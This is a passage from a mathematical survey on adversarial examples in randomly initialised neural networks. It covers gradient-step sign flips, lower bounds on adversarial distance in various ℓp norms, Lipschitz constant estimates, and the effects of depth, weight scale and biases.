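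For a Gaussian matrix, this distribution is simple. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussians, and we learn that their sum is 3. Then (z₁, z₂) equals (1.5, 1.5) plus a random multiple of (1, −1). Learning the sum doesn't change the distribution of this multiple, because the two are independent. In general, linear observations of a standard Gaussian vector fix some of its components and leave the distribution of the perpendicular ones unchanged.

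A gradient step uses the weight matrix W three times. The network first computes g = Wx, the input sums of the hidden neurons. Backpropagation then computes ∇f(x) = Wᵀq, where q = Da has entries a_iσ′(g_i). Finally, the network computes Wx′. By the time of the third use, the calculation has used W only through Wx and Wᵀq, and q depends on W only through Wx. The conditioning lemma of Montanari and Wu, applied to this case, gives

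W = gxᵀ/d + q(P∇f(x))ᵀ/‖q‖² + QW̃P,

where P removes the component along x, Q removes the component along q, and W̃ is a fresh copy of W, independent of everything computed so far. The first two terms contain all the information that the first two uses revealed.

### The hidden layer after the step

The new input sums are Wx′ = g − τS·W∇f(x). Multiplying the formula for W by ∇f(x) gives three terms:

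- a multiple of g, with coefficient (g·q)/d, since x·∇f(x) = g·q,
- a multiple of q, with coefficient ‖P∇f(x)‖²/‖q‖², which is close to 1,
- fresh Gaussian noise, of size ‖P∇f(x)‖/√d in each neuron.

With b_i = √m·a_i, so that the b_i are standard Gaussians, the input sum of neuron i after the step is therefore

g′_i = (1 − μ)g_i − βb_iσ′(g_i) − γu_i,

where the u_i are independent standard Gaussians and

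μ = τS(g·q)/d, β ≈ τS/√m, γ = S‖P∇f(x)‖/√d.

The fresh noise has no component along q. Montanari and Wu add one to make the u_i exactly independent, and correct β to compensate.

The coefficients μ, β and γ tend to zero as d and m grow, at rates of about 1/d, 1/√m and 1/√d respectively. For ReLU neurons with d = 784, m = 1,000 and S = 2, μ is typically about 0.001, β is 0.06 and γ is 0.05. The input sums are of order 1, so the step hardly disturbs any single neuron.

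The shift by βb_iσ′(g_i) nevertheless changes the output, because it is aligned with the output weights. To first order, neuron i contributes −a_iσ′(g_i) · βb_iσ′(g_i) = −β√m·a_i²σ′(g_i)² to the change in f. If f(x) is positive, all of these contributions are negative or zero, and they add up to about −S times the average of σ′(g)², which is −1.0 in the ReLU example. The noise terms have random signs, so they mostly cancel and add up to about 0.04.

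The shift's effect on the output does not depend on the width. Each of the m neurons shifts by about S/√m and has an output weight of about 1/√m, so it contributes an amount of order S/m, and the total is of order S. In a layer with a million neurons, each neuron would shift by only about 0.002, far less than the noise of 0.05, but the total effect would be the same.

### From the hidden layer to the output

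A rigorous proof has to bound the error of this first-order calculation. The exact change in the output is

f(x′) − f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_i b_i [σ((1 − μ)g_i − βb_iσ′(g_i) − γu_i) − σ(g_i)].

If μ, β and γ were constants, this would be a sum of m independent, identically distributed terms, and the central limit theorem would apply. Each term would have a tiny variance, because the bracket is zero when all three coefficients are zero. But the coefficients are random and depend on the same b_i, g_i and u_i as the terms, so in principle they could take values that make the sum unusually large.

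Montanari and Wu rule this out with a uniform central limit theorem, which holds for all values of μ, β and γ between −1 and 1 at once. They treat the sum's deviation from its mean as a random function of these three coefficients. As m grows, this function approaches a continuous Gaussian process that equals zero when all three coefficients are zero, so its largest value near that point is small. The actual coefficients very probably lie near that point, so the actual deviation is very probably small too.

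Like a covering argument, this step controls infinitely many cases at once, but the cases form a three-dimensional cube regardless of d and m. Covering them at resolution ε takes a number of pieces that grows like ε^(−3), compared with ε^(−2d) for the pairs of directions and displacements in Bubeck and colleagues' proof. This step therefore sets no upper limit on the width.

The mean of the sum remains. For a standard Gaussian b, Stein's lemma states that E[bφ(b)] = E[φ′(b)] for any well-behaved function φ. The variable b appears inside σ with coefficient −βσ′(g), so the mean of the whole sum is

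−√m·β·E[σ′(g)σ′((1 − μ)g − βbσ′(g) − γu)].

Here √m·β tends to τS. The two slopes become equal as the coefficients vanish, so the expectation tends to E[σ′(g)²]. The result is

f(x′) ≈ f(x) − τS·E[σ′(g)²],

with an error that tends to zero in probability. This is the change that an exactly linear function would show, since ‖∇f(x)‖² is also close to E[σ′(g)²].

The proof requires the activation function σ to be continuous and not constant. Its slope σ′(t) must exist and be continuous almost everywhere, and must grow no faster than a power of t. ReLU, tanh and all non-constant polynomials qualify. Montanari and Wu point out that near-linearity is therefore not due simply to a smooth activation function. Even the shifted ReLU, max(0, t − 1), qualifies when ‖x‖ = √d. The proof needs almost no change if ‖x‖ is any other constant multiple of √d.

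### The flip probability

The sign changes if |f(x)| is less than S·E[σ′(g)²]. For large m, f(x) is close to a Gaussian with variance E[σ(g)²], so the flip probability tends to

P(|Z| < S·E[σ′(g)²]/√E[σ(g)²]),

where Z is a standard Gaussian. For the ReLU, both expectations are 1/2, so the threshold is S/√2 and the probability is erf(S/2), where erf is the error function.

| Step size S | Step length, ReLU | Share of input length at d = 784 | Flip probability, ReLU | Flip probability, tanh |
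|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 2.5% | 52% | 54% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 5.1% | 84% | 86% |
| 4 | 2.83 | 10.1% | 99.5% | 99.7% |

For the ReLU, the threshold S/√2 is also the length of the step. The probability that a step of length r flips the sign therefore equals the probability that the linearised distance is below r, so the linearised distance correctly predicts where the sign changes along the gradient.

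No fixed step size S gives a flip probability of 1, because the output is occasionally too far from zero, so in the theorem the step size grows with d. For any sequence that tends to infinity, however slowly, there are step sizes below it for which the flip probability tends to 1 while the step's length divided by ‖x‖ tends to 0.

### The Gaussian process limit

Montanari and Wu's results allow the width m to grow arbitrarily fast with d, so they also apply to the limiting Gaussian process G. For each d, one can choose m so large that the network is practically indistinguishable from G. Bubeck and colleagues' restriction to subexponential width therefore does not mean that wider networks are more robust to gradient steps.

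For one hidden layer of ReLUs, we can also apply conditioning to the process directly. The step depends on G only through ∇G(x), because G(x) = ∇G(x)·x determines the sign τ. Fixing the gradient therefore fixes x′, and G(x′) is then an ordinary Gaussian variable whose mean and variance follow from the kernel. If θ is the small angle between x and x′, the mean is approximately

G(x) − (1 − θ/π)·τS‖∇G(x)‖²,

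and the variance is about 2θ³/(3π).

For d = 784 and S = 2, the angle is about 0.05 radians. The expected change in the output is then about 1, only 1.6 percent smaller than for an exactly linear function, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The squared length of the gradient is a larger source of variation, differing by about 5 percent between draws. An infinitely wide ReLU layer is therefore already very close to linear along its gradient for inputs the size of an MNIST image.

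### Explicit error bounds

The uniform central limit theorem gives no rate of convergence, so the first theorem of Montanari and Wu does not say how large d and m must be. Their second theorem does, for activation functions with a finite Lipschitz constant L (taken to be at least 1). Choose a small number ξ and a step size proportional to √log(1/ξ). If d is at least of order log(1/ξ)/ξ and m is at least a power of log(1/ξ), and if the slopes before and after the step remain sufficiently correlated, the step fails to flip the sign with probability at most

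3ξ + C₀ [e^(−cd) + (σ(0)⁴ + L⁴)/m + 2L(d^(−1/4) + m^(−1/4))],

where c and C₀ are positive constants. The term 3ξ covers, among other things, draws in which the output is too far from zero for the chosen step.

The fourth-root terms dominate when d and m are large. With d = 784, m = 1,000 and L = 1, they come to 0.73 even if C₀ is only 1. Reducing them to 0.01 would require d and m to both be about 26 billion. The rate is this slow because Montanari and Wu bound the average size of the largest fluctuation and then apply Markov's inequality, which uses only that average. The lemma behind the theorem gives a better rate for a fixed step size, with terms of order 1/√d and 1/√m instead of the fourth roots.

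Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs*, also use conditioning to obtain explicit convergence rates. They build the finite network and its Gaussian limit from the same noise, one operation at a time, so the gap between them depends only on the difference between their conditional means and covariances. For Lipschitz activation functions, the gap in Wasserstein distance is at most a constant times the sum of 1/√width over the hidden layers. However, they fix the input dimension, and their programs do not include multiplication by a transposed weight matrix, which a gradient step requires.

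### Several hidden layers

Montanari and Wu's third theorem covers any fixed number L of hidden layers. The activation function may differ between layers, but must satisfy the same conditions as before. The input dimension and all the widths must tend to infinity, but they can do so at any relative rates. As with one hidden layer, the flip probability tends to 1 with step sizes that grow arbitrarily slowly.

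The proof goes through the layers in order. Let g_ℓ be the input sums of layer ℓ at x, and η_ℓ the gradient of the output with respect to them. After the step, the input sums are

g′_ℓ = (1 − μ_ℓ)g_ℓ − β_ℓη_ℓ − γ_ℓu_ℓ,

which has the same form as before: a slight rescaling, a shift in the direction that reduces the output, and fresh noise. The next weight matrix has already appeared once in the forward pass and once in backpropagation, so the conditioning lemma applies again and gives the same form for layer ℓ + 1. The coefficients μ_ℓ and γ_ℓ vanish in every layer. The coefficient β_ℓ stays of order 1, because the entries of η_ℓ are already small.

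The remaining task is to show that later layers do not cancel the shift. When f(x) is positive, β₁ is close to S, and Montanari and Wu prove that

β_{ℓ+1} ≥ α_{ℓ+1}β_ℓ + R_{ℓ+1},

up to a vanishing error. The numbers α_{ℓ+1} are positive constants, and the distribution of the random variable R_{ℓ+1} does not depend on S, d or the widths. A large enough S therefore outweighs the random terms in every layer, and the output changes by −β_L times a positive constant.

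The recursion does not give the flip probability at a fixed S, because it is only an inequality with an unspecified random term. For ReLU networks within the range of widths that Bartlett and colleagues cover, local linearity implies that a gradient step of length r flips the sign with probability close to P(|Z| < r), the same as with one hidden layer.

### Limits of the method

Conditioning works for directions computed from the weights with a few matrix multiplications. Montanari and Wu expect it to be useful for studying other attacks. A simple example is the direction Wᵀa, which a ReLU network shares across inputs. A step −cWᵀa shifts neuron i by −ca_i instead of −τSa_iσ′(g_i), and the same argument gives an output change of −c·E[σ′(g)]. This change is −c/2 for the ReLU at any width, and zero for an even function such as |t|.

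The method also depends on Gaussian weights. Fixing some projections of W leaves the others independent only if W is Gaussian, and Stein's lemma requires Gaussian output weights as well. The ±1/√m output weights of Bubeck and colleagues would need a different argument in place of Stein's lemma.

This proof gives much weaker probability bounds than covering arguments do. Its failure probability is of order d^(−1/4), so a union bound covers fewer than about d^(1/4) inputs, which is about five for d = 784. By contrast, for smooth activation functions and widths between about d^1.5 and e^√d, the theorem of Bubeck and colleagues allows a failure probability as small as e^(−c√d) for some constant c, with a step that grows only like d^(1/4). A union bound then covers a number of inputs exponential in √d.

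The existence proof for convolutional networks in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* also has no upper limit on width, whereas Daniely and Mehalel's single-step theorem requires a limit on how much the layers widen.

Bounding the gradient throughout a ball shows both that a gradient step works and that no much shorter step works in any direction. The main drawback of Montanari and Wu's proof is that it loses the second result. Their theorems give only an upper bound on the adversarial distance, so they do not exclude a far shorter step in a direction that no simple formula describes.

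## How close a sign change can be: lower bounds and the choice of norm

Proving that no sign change is much closer than the one a gradient step finds requires ruling out every much shorter perturbation. De Palma and colleagues did this for infinitely wide networks, and bounds on Lipschitz constants now do it for finite ones. These bounds are tighter in some norms than in others.

### Distances in other norms

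For p ≥ 1, the ℓp norm of a perturbation u is

‖u‖_p = (|u₁|^p + … + |u_d|^p)^(1/p).

The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, and the ℓ∞ norm, the limit of the ℓp norm as p grows, is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate.

To first order, u changes the output by ∇f(x)·u. Hölder's inequality limits this to ‖∇f(x)‖_q ‖u‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and for every gradient some u reaches the limit. The ℓq norm is the dual norm of the ℓp norm. If f were exactly linear, the smallest ℓp change that brings the output to zero would therefore be

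|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖_q.

For p = 2, the dual norm is again ℓ2, which gives the linearised distance from earlier. For p = ∞, the dual norm is ℓ1, and the best perturbation moves every coordinate by the same amount, with signs taken from the gradient. For p = 1, the dual norm is ℓ∞, and the best perturbation changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient entry.

In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient is a random length times z/√d, where z is a standard Gaussian vector. The entries of z have an average absolute value of √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. With one wide hidden layer, the random length is about 0.71, so the ℓ1 norm of the gradient is about 0.56√d. The largest absolute value among the d entries of z is typically 3.3 for d = 784 and 4.6 for d = 150,528, and it grows roughly like √(2 log d).

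| Quantity | d = 784 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm of the gradient | 15.8 | 219 |
| ℓ2 norm of the gradient | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| ℓ∞ norm of the gradient | 0.084 | 0.0084 |
| Median linearised ℓ∞ distance | 0.030 | 0.0022 |
| Median linearised ℓ2 distance | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Median linearised ℓ1 distance | 5.7 | 57 |

The distances assume that no few coordinates dominate the input. In the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms too, they do not depend on depth.

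Suppose the root-mean-square intensity of an 8-bit image is half the full range. One grey level is then 0.0078 in these units. The median ℓ∞ change is about four grey levels per pixel for a 28 × 28 image, but about a quarter of a level for a 224 × 224 colour image.

The ℓ1 distances are less certain. For d = 784, the smallest ℓ1 perturbation that flips the sign under the linear approximation changes one coordinate by 5.7, although a typical coordinate has size 1. Its Euclidean length is a fifth of the input's, so the linear approximation may be poor. Spreading the change over the ten coordinates with the largest gradient entries raises the ℓ1 norm to about 6.7 but lowers the Euclidean length to about 2.1.

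### Growth with the input dimension

If an adversary can change every coordinate by a fixed ε, the output changes by up to ε‖∇f(x)‖₁ to first order, which grows like √d. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) proved that this growth rate is nearly independent of the architecture. It also corrected the 2014 argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, which predicted growth proportional to d because it held the size of the weights fixed. At initialisation, the weights shrink like 1/√d.

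The theorem covers ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers, under these assumptions:

- Each ReLU is active with probability 1/2, independently of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and every path through the network crosses a layer at most once.
- The weights have mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and different weights of the same neuron are uncorrelated.
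- The paths from each input coordinate to the output pass through neurons with the same numbers of inputs.

The proof expands the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ as a sum over all paths from coordinate i to the output, where each active path contributes the product of its weights. The contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so the mean square of the derivative is the sum of their mean squares. Each neuron on a path contributes a factor of 2/n for the weight and, if it has a ReLU, another factor of 1/2 for the chance of being active. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use 1/n for every neuron, which omits a factor of 2 when the output neuron has no ReLU.

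Suppose a random walk starts at the output and moves backwards, choosing among the n inputs of each neuron with equal probability. The probability that it follows a given path is also the product of the factors 1/n, so the mean square of ∂f/∂xᵢ is the probability that the walk ends at coordinate i. These probabilities add up to 1, and the last assumption makes them equal, so each is 1/d. A typical gradient entry therefore has size 1/√d, and the ℓ1 norm, a sum of d absolute values, is of order √d, regardless of the network's depth and width.

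For fully connected networks without biases, the first assumption holds exactly at a single input because of the sign symmetry of the weights. Convolutional networks satisfy the last assumption except near image borders. The theorem does not cover residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output with a fixed weight of 1, or average pooling. Average pooling replaces each group of *a* numbers with their mean, so its weights are 1/*a*, much smaller than random weights of size about 1/√*a*. An average pooling layer divides the Euclidean norm of the gradient by √*a*.

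The theorem is about the size of gradients, which depends on the scale of the weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues study the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of classification error, which also depends on this scale. Finding the distance to a sign change also requires local linearity and a bound on the output.

### A lower bound for infinitely wide networks

The theorem of De Palma and colleagues excludes all sufficiently small perturbations at once, without assuming local linearity. It applies to a fixed input and to random ReLU networks with Gaussian weights and biases, in the limit of infinite width. The layers can be fully connected or convolutional, with skip connections and pooling. For a fully connected network, the probability of a sign change within an ℓ1 distance r of x is at most δ whenever r is below a constant times

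δ√d / (log d)^(3/2).

The lower bound on the ℓ1 distance also gives a bound in every other ℓp norm, because ‖u‖₁ ≤ d^(1−1/p) ‖u‖_p. The ℓp distance is therefore at least of order d^(1/p−1/2), up to logarithms. An input whose coordinates all have size about 1 has ‖x‖_p ≈ d^(1/p), so its adversarial distance in every ℓp norm is at least of order ‖x‖_p/√d, up to logarithms. The linearised distances have the same order, again up to logarithms.

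The proof uses two properties of the limiting Gaussian process G. For some constants C and M, the standard deviation of G(x) is at least C‖x‖, and that of G(x) − G(y) is at most MC‖x − y‖. Together they mean G is large compared with how much it can change over a short distance. For fully connected ReLU networks, M = 1 whatever the depth and the variances of the weights and biases. Pooling makes M larger, which weakens the guarantee.

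The argument then has four steps:

1. Fix the value G(x) = g₀. At a nearby point y, the process is now g₀K(x, y)/K(x, x) plus a Gaussian fluctuation with mean zero, which vanishes at x. The first part stays close to g₀, so a sign change requires a fluctuation of about |g₀| somewhere in the ball.
2. Bound the expected maximum of the fluctuation over the ball. De Palma and colleagues use Dudley's theorem, which derives such a bound from the number of small balls needed to cover the region at each scale.
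3. Apply the Borell–TIS inequality. It shows that the maximum rarely exceeds its expected value by more than a few times the largest standard deviation at any single point.
4. Average over g₀. A sign change is likely only when |g₀| is below the maximum fluctuation, and since g₀ is Gaussian, the probability of this is roughly proportional to the radius r.

De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's constants are far from sharp. For d = 784 and δ = 1/2, the theorem guarantees an ℓ1 distance of 0.14, while the linearised median is 5.7. They attribute this looseness to Dudley's theorem and to their estimate of how many balls cover the ℓ1 ball.

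A different tool in step 2 removes most of this loss. The Sudakov–Fernique inequality compares two Gaussian processes: if the differences between values of one process never have a larger variance than those of the other, its expected maximum is no larger either. For a fully connected ReLU network, we can compare the fluctuation with the random linear function C g·u, where g is a standard Gaussian vector and u is the displacement from x. The expected maximum of this function over an ℓp ball of radius r is Cr·E‖g‖_q. The dual norm of a Gaussian vector appears again, as it did in the linearised distance. With the other steps unchanged, the probability of a sign change within r is at most

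P(|Z| < r·E‖g‖_q / (√d − ρ)) + ρ/(√d − ρ),

where Z is a standard Gaussian and ρ is the largest Euclidean length in the ball (r for p ≤ 2, and r√d for p = ∞).

For d = 784, the median adversarial distance is at least 0.62 in the ℓ2 norm, 0.027 in ℓ∞ and 3.4 in ℓ1. The corresponding linearised medians are 0.67, 0.030 and 5.7. For d = 150,528, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ bounds are within 1 percent of the linearised medians, but the ℓ1 bound is 38, compared with a linearised median of 57. So at a typical input to an infinitely wide ReLU network of any fixed depth, an adversary who searches every direction can find a sign change at best slightly closer than the linearised ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance.

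Because Hanin's proof also controls the Lipschitz constant, the bound carries over to finite networks as their width grows, but without a rate.

For a perturbation direction fixed in advance, De Palma and colleagues get a much stronger guarantee by replacing the maximum over a ball with Rice's formula, which gives the expected number of zeros of a Gaussian process along a line. For a fully connected network, the chance of a sign change along that direction within 31 percent of the distance to the origin is at most one half.

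Both guarantees also extend to an idealised form of training. Suppose the correct labels come from a random network of the same architecture, and Bayesian inference draws a classifier from the networks that fit the training labels. Averaged over the possible labels, this classifier has the same distribution as an untrained network, so the same bounds apply.

### The largest gradient anywhere

The Lipschitz constant gives lower bounds on the adversarial distance at finite width. In the ℓp norm it equals the largest value of ‖∇f(x)‖_q over all inputs where the gradient exists. Since the output cannot change faster than this, the distance from x to a sign change is at least |f(x)| divided by the Lipschitz constant. A single upper bound on the constant therefore covers all inputs, but it may be pessimistic if the steepest point is far steeper than a typical one.

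Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, showed that for one hidden layer of ReLUs, the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm and the length of the gradient at a typical input differ by only a constant factor. In the scaling used here, the Lipschitz constant is very probably between 1/8 and an absolute constant, and the typical gradient length is 0.71. The result holds for any width and any distribution of the biases, provided d and m are not small.

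The lower bound comes from comparing the ReLU network with the linear network aᵀWx, whose Lipschitz constant is ‖Wᵀa‖. Consider a line in the direction of Wᵀa. Far out at one end, only the neurons whose weights have a positive component along the line are active, and at the other end only those with a negative component. The slopes at the two ends add up to ‖Wᵀa‖, so at least one of them is at least ‖Wᵀa‖/2. Geuchen and colleagues point out that this comparison can fail with two hidden layers, because the ReLUs can make the whole network constant when the linear network is not.

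The proof of the upper bound fixes the hidden weights and treats the slope in a direction v at an input x as a Gaussian variable that depends on the output weights. Dudley's theorem then bounds its maximum over all x and v. The number of possible activation patterns grows with the width m, but many patterns differ in only a small fraction of the neurons and give nearly the same slope. The number of substantially different patterns depends on d, not on m, so the bound holds without an upper limit on the width.

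Together with Montanari and Wu's theorem, this shows that the typical Euclidean distance to a sign change is of order 1 for one hidden layer of ReLUs at every large width. This includes widths exponential in d, for which the earlier covering arguments gave no lower bound.

For deeper networks, the bounds of Geuchen and colleagues were further apart. Relative to the typical gradient length of 2^(−L/2), their lower bound is 1/4, and their upper bound is a constant times

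(3√2)^L · √log(em/(d + 1)).

The first factor is about 1,400 for five hidden layers. It arises because the proof multiplies bounds on how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector, even though there may be no vector that is stretched by the maximum amount in every layer.

Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) removed the exponential factor and the dependence on width for networks without biases in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*. They proved matching upper and lower bounds showing that the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is of order √log(eL) times the typical gradient length, where L is the number of hidden layers. The factor √log(eL) is 1.8 for ten hidden layers and 2.4 for a hundred, so the steepest point of even a very deep network is only moderately steeper than a typical one.

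The result requires a width of at least a constant times dL⁶ log(eL). With ten hidden layers and d = 784, that would be about 2.6 billion neurons per layer even if the constant were 1. An earlier version of the paper left a logarithmic gap between the bounds. The October 2026 revision closed it with a proof that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra drafted and the authors checked and rewrote.

For networks with biases, a gap remains between the lower and upper bounds. The lower bound still holds, because far from the origin the biases become negligible and the network behaves like one without them. For common bias distributions, such as a fixed Gaussian, the upper bound has √L + √log m in place of √log(eL). Dirksen and colleagues' proof for this case has to cover a ball whose radius grows exponentially with depth, so the logarithm of the number of grid points grows in proportion to L. Covering the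 unit sphere is enough for networks without biases, because their gradient is constant along every ray from the origin.

### Why the behaviour changes at p = 2

The results of Dirksen and colleagues cover every ℓp norm. With the common factor 2^(−L/2) left out, the orders of magnitude are:

| Norm of the perturbation | Gradient's dual norm at a typical input | Largest value anywhere |
|---|---|---|
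| ℓ∞ | √d | √(d log(eL)) |
| ℓp with p ≥ 2 | d^(1/2−1/p) | d^(1/2−1/p) · √log(eL) |
| ℓ1 | √(log d / d) | √log(eL) |

For p ≥ 2, the typical and largest values differ only by a factor of √log(eL). For p below 2, the largest value no longer depends on d, but the typical value shrinks as d grows. At p = 1, the ratio between them is of order √(d/log d), even with one hidden layer.

Letting the input vary does not change the order of the largest gradient norm, because the adversary already has many directions to choose from at a fixed input. The largest of N Gaussian variables with standard deviation s is about s√(2 log N). A random network's slope in a fixed direction is of order 1/√d, and the Euclidean norm of its gradient at one input is the maximum slope over all unit directions. The number of these directions is effectively exponential in d, so log N is of order d and the maximum is of order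 √d · 1/√d = 1. Varying the input as well increases log N by only a constant factor, so the maximum stays of order 1.

For an ℓ1 perturbation at a fixed input, the candidates are the 2d coordinate directions, and the output's maximum rate of change along them is only of order √(log d / d). Letting the input vary raises the number of choices from 2d to exponentially many, so there is some input at which changing a single coordinate moves the output about as fast as a step along the gradient does at a typical input.

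To prove this for one hidden layer, Dirksen and colleagues consider only inputs whose first coordinate is zero. The activation pattern then doesn't depend on the weights attached to that coordinate, so for each pattern, the slope along the coordinate is a sum of independent random terms. They then apply Sudakov's inequality, which gives a lower bound on the maximum of a Gaussian process when many of its values are sufficiently different. The weights can't be separated this way in deeper networks, so the revised proof instead compares outputs at two points a distance of order 1/L apart, for inputs on the unit sphere.

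The factor √log(eL) comes from the same count. In a network with L hidden layers, moving the input by an angle of about 1/L is enough to change the gradient substantially, because each layer adds a small change. The number of substantially different gradients is therefore about L^d, and the square root of its logarithm is √(d log L).

Dividing |f(x)| by the Lipschitz constant gives the right order for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances to a sign change at fixed depth, but not for the ℓ1 distance. In ℓ1, it guarantees only a distance of order 1, while the infinite-width bound shows that a typical input is about √(d/log d) away from a sign change.

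Inputs that depend on the weights can have a large output but a gradient of the usual length. With one hidden layer, an example is an input x along Wᵀa, the direction that all the gradients share. For d = 784 and a wide hidden layer, its output is about √d/2 = 14, twenty times the typical size, and its linearised distance to a sign change is about 20 instead of 0.67.

### Derivatives of tanh networks over a cube

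Bounds on the first derivative do not control how quickly the gradient changes. *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random Tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube* (Dick, Feischl and Zehetgruber, August 2026) bounds higher-order derivatives as well as the first, simultaneously at every input in the cube [0, 1]^d. The networks have arbitrary fixed biases and at least two hidden layers, all of width m. They use Xavier initialisation, in which the variance of each weight is 2 divided by the total number of inputs and outputs of its layer.

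Let η be the allowed probability of failure. If m is at least a constant times

L³d²(1 + log d) + L²(1 + log(L/η)),

then every mixed derivative with respect to k different coordinates is at most

C₀ · k! · (C₁L)^(k−1) · 3^k

in absolute value, where C₀ and C₁ are absolute constants. For k = 1 the bound does not depend on depth, and the Euclidean Lipschitz constant over the cube is at most 3C₀√d. For k = 2 it grows in proportion to L. With two hidden layers and d = 784, the width condition would require about 38 million neurons per layer even if its constant were 1.

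Dick and colleagues follow only the vectors that arise when one differentiates the network with respect to an input coordinate. Each weight matrix is independent of the layers before it and barely changes the length of a vector fixed in advance. A covering argument extends this to all the vectors that arise anywhere in the cube, with a stretch of at most about 1 + 1/L per layer. Over L layers these factors multiply to a constant. A direct calculation would again multiply the maximum stretch of each weight matrix, which gives a factor of about 2^L because a large square Gaussian matrix with weight variance 1/m can double the length of some vectors.

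The Lipschitz bound is nevertheless much larger than a typical gradient. At a fixed input, the last step in computing a partial derivative is a dot product between a vector of bounded length and independent output weights of size about √(2/m), so the partial derivative is only of order 1/√m, whereas the bound is a constant. Without biases, the output is also small, at most of order √(d/m) at a typical input. Dividing the output by the Lipschitz bound therefore gives a lower bound on the adversarial distance of only order 1/√m, which tends to zero as the network widens.

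The second-order bounds are more relevant to local linearity, but the theorem covers only derivatives with respect to different coordinates. It leaves out ∂²f/∂xᵢ², the curvature along a single coordinate, so it does not bound how much the gradient changes in every direction.

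## The effects of depth, weight scale and convolution

Each hidden layer multiplies the length of the gradient by a factor that depends on the weight variance and the activation function. These factors compound over many layers, but a longer gradient does not always mean that a smaller perturbation can change the output's sign. In a very deep ReLU network, the gradient can have ordinary length and still not lead to a sign change. Convolutional networks use the same weights at many positions, which undermines the independence that the earlier proofs rely on.

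### The growth factor of a layer

Let V be the weight variance times the number of inputs to the layer, so that V = 1 in the scaling used so far, and let B be the variance of the biases. Backpropagation through a layer multiplies each gradient entry by a slope σ′(g_i) and then applies the transposed weight matrix. In a wide network this matrix acts like a fresh random one, so with layers of equal width the squared gradient norm changes by an average factor of

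χ = V · E[σ′(g)²],

where g is a Gaussian variable with the same variance as the layer's input sums. This variance follows the kernel recursion, now with V and B included, so its value in the next layer is V·E[σ(g)²] + B. For functions like tanh it soon settles at a fixed value.

The squared distance between two nearby inputs grows by the same factor χ on its way through the network. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, use it to separate three regimes:

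- If χ < 1, gradients vanish exponentially with depth and all inputs converge to the same output. This is the ordered phase.
- If χ > 1, gradients explode and nearby inputs move apart. This is the chaotic phase. For tanh, even very similar inputs end up with a fixed correlation below 1, and at infinite width and depth the output is discontinuous everywhere.
- If χ = 1, gradients keep their length. This boundary is the edge of chaos.

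For the ReLU, E[σ′(g)²] = 1/2, so χ = V/2 and gradients persist at V = 2.

Tanh behaves differently because it limits the size of the output. With V = 4 and no biases, χ settles at about 1.36. Adding 20 layers increases the gradient norm about 22-fold but leaves the typical size of the output unchanged, so the linearised distance |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ shrinks by the same factor. With V = 1 and no biases, the signal shrinks into the nearly linear part of tanh. The squared output and squared gradient norm then both fall like 1/L, so the linearised distance stays of order 1.

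### When the scale cancels

In a ReLU network without biases, changing V multiplies the output and the gradient by the same number, so χ has no effect on the linearised distance. Biases break this cancellation because they add to the output without adding to the gradient.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023), in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, make the difference explicit. At any input, a ReLU network has the form f(x) = ∇f(x)·x + a(x), where a(x) collects the contributions of the biases. They prove that for large widths, ∇f(x) and a(x) are independent and Gaussian. Each gradient coordinate has variance χ^L/d, and a(x) has variance

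(B/2) · (1 + χ + χ² + … + χ^(L−1)).

In simulations with ten layers of 5,000 neurons and d = 1,000, a gradient coordinate closely followed the predicted Gaussian.

With V = 1, B = 0.01, d = 784 and 20 hidden layers, the gradient norm is about 0.001, while the biases contribute about 0.1 to the output. The median linearised distance is 69, more than twice the input's length of 28. The biases effectively fix the output's sign, so no small perturbation will change it. At V = 2 with the same B, the median is 0.71, close to the 0.67 of a network without biases. The weight scale can therefore determine whether an untrained network with biases is sensitive to small perturbations.

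### Depth relative to width

The factor χ describes an average, and a single network may be far from it. Hanin's proof of the Gaussian process limit keeps the depth fixed, so the fluctuations from each layer vanish as the widths grow. Hanin and Nica let depth and width grow together. They find that the logarithm of the derivative's squared length is nearly Gaussian, with variance β = 5L/m for L hidden layers of equal width m and, at V = 2, mean −β/2.

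The order of the two limits therefore matters. If the width goes to infinity first, β tends to zero and the length becomes deterministic. If the depth goes to infinity first, the logarithm drifts without bound. If both grow in proportion, β stays constant and the fluctuations remain. For example, with a hundred layers of 1,000 neurons, β = 0.5 and a gradient coordinate has an excess kurtosis of about 1.9. A thousand layers of 10,000 neurons give the same values, so gradient coordinates do not become Gaussian in this limit, even though every layer becomes infinitely wide.

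The result hardly depends on the shape of the weight distribution, which enters only through a small term from the first layer. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves a similar result for the norm of the whole Jacobian, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In wide networks of fixed depth, this norm is the same for a broad class of random weights as for Gaussian weights.

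The negative mean −β/2 implies that a typical gradient is shorter than average. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) explains this with a product of random factors. If each layer multiplies a quantity by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, its mean over networks stays constant, but in most networks it shrinks by about 1 percent every two layers, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The few networks in which most factors are 1.1 keep the mean from falling.

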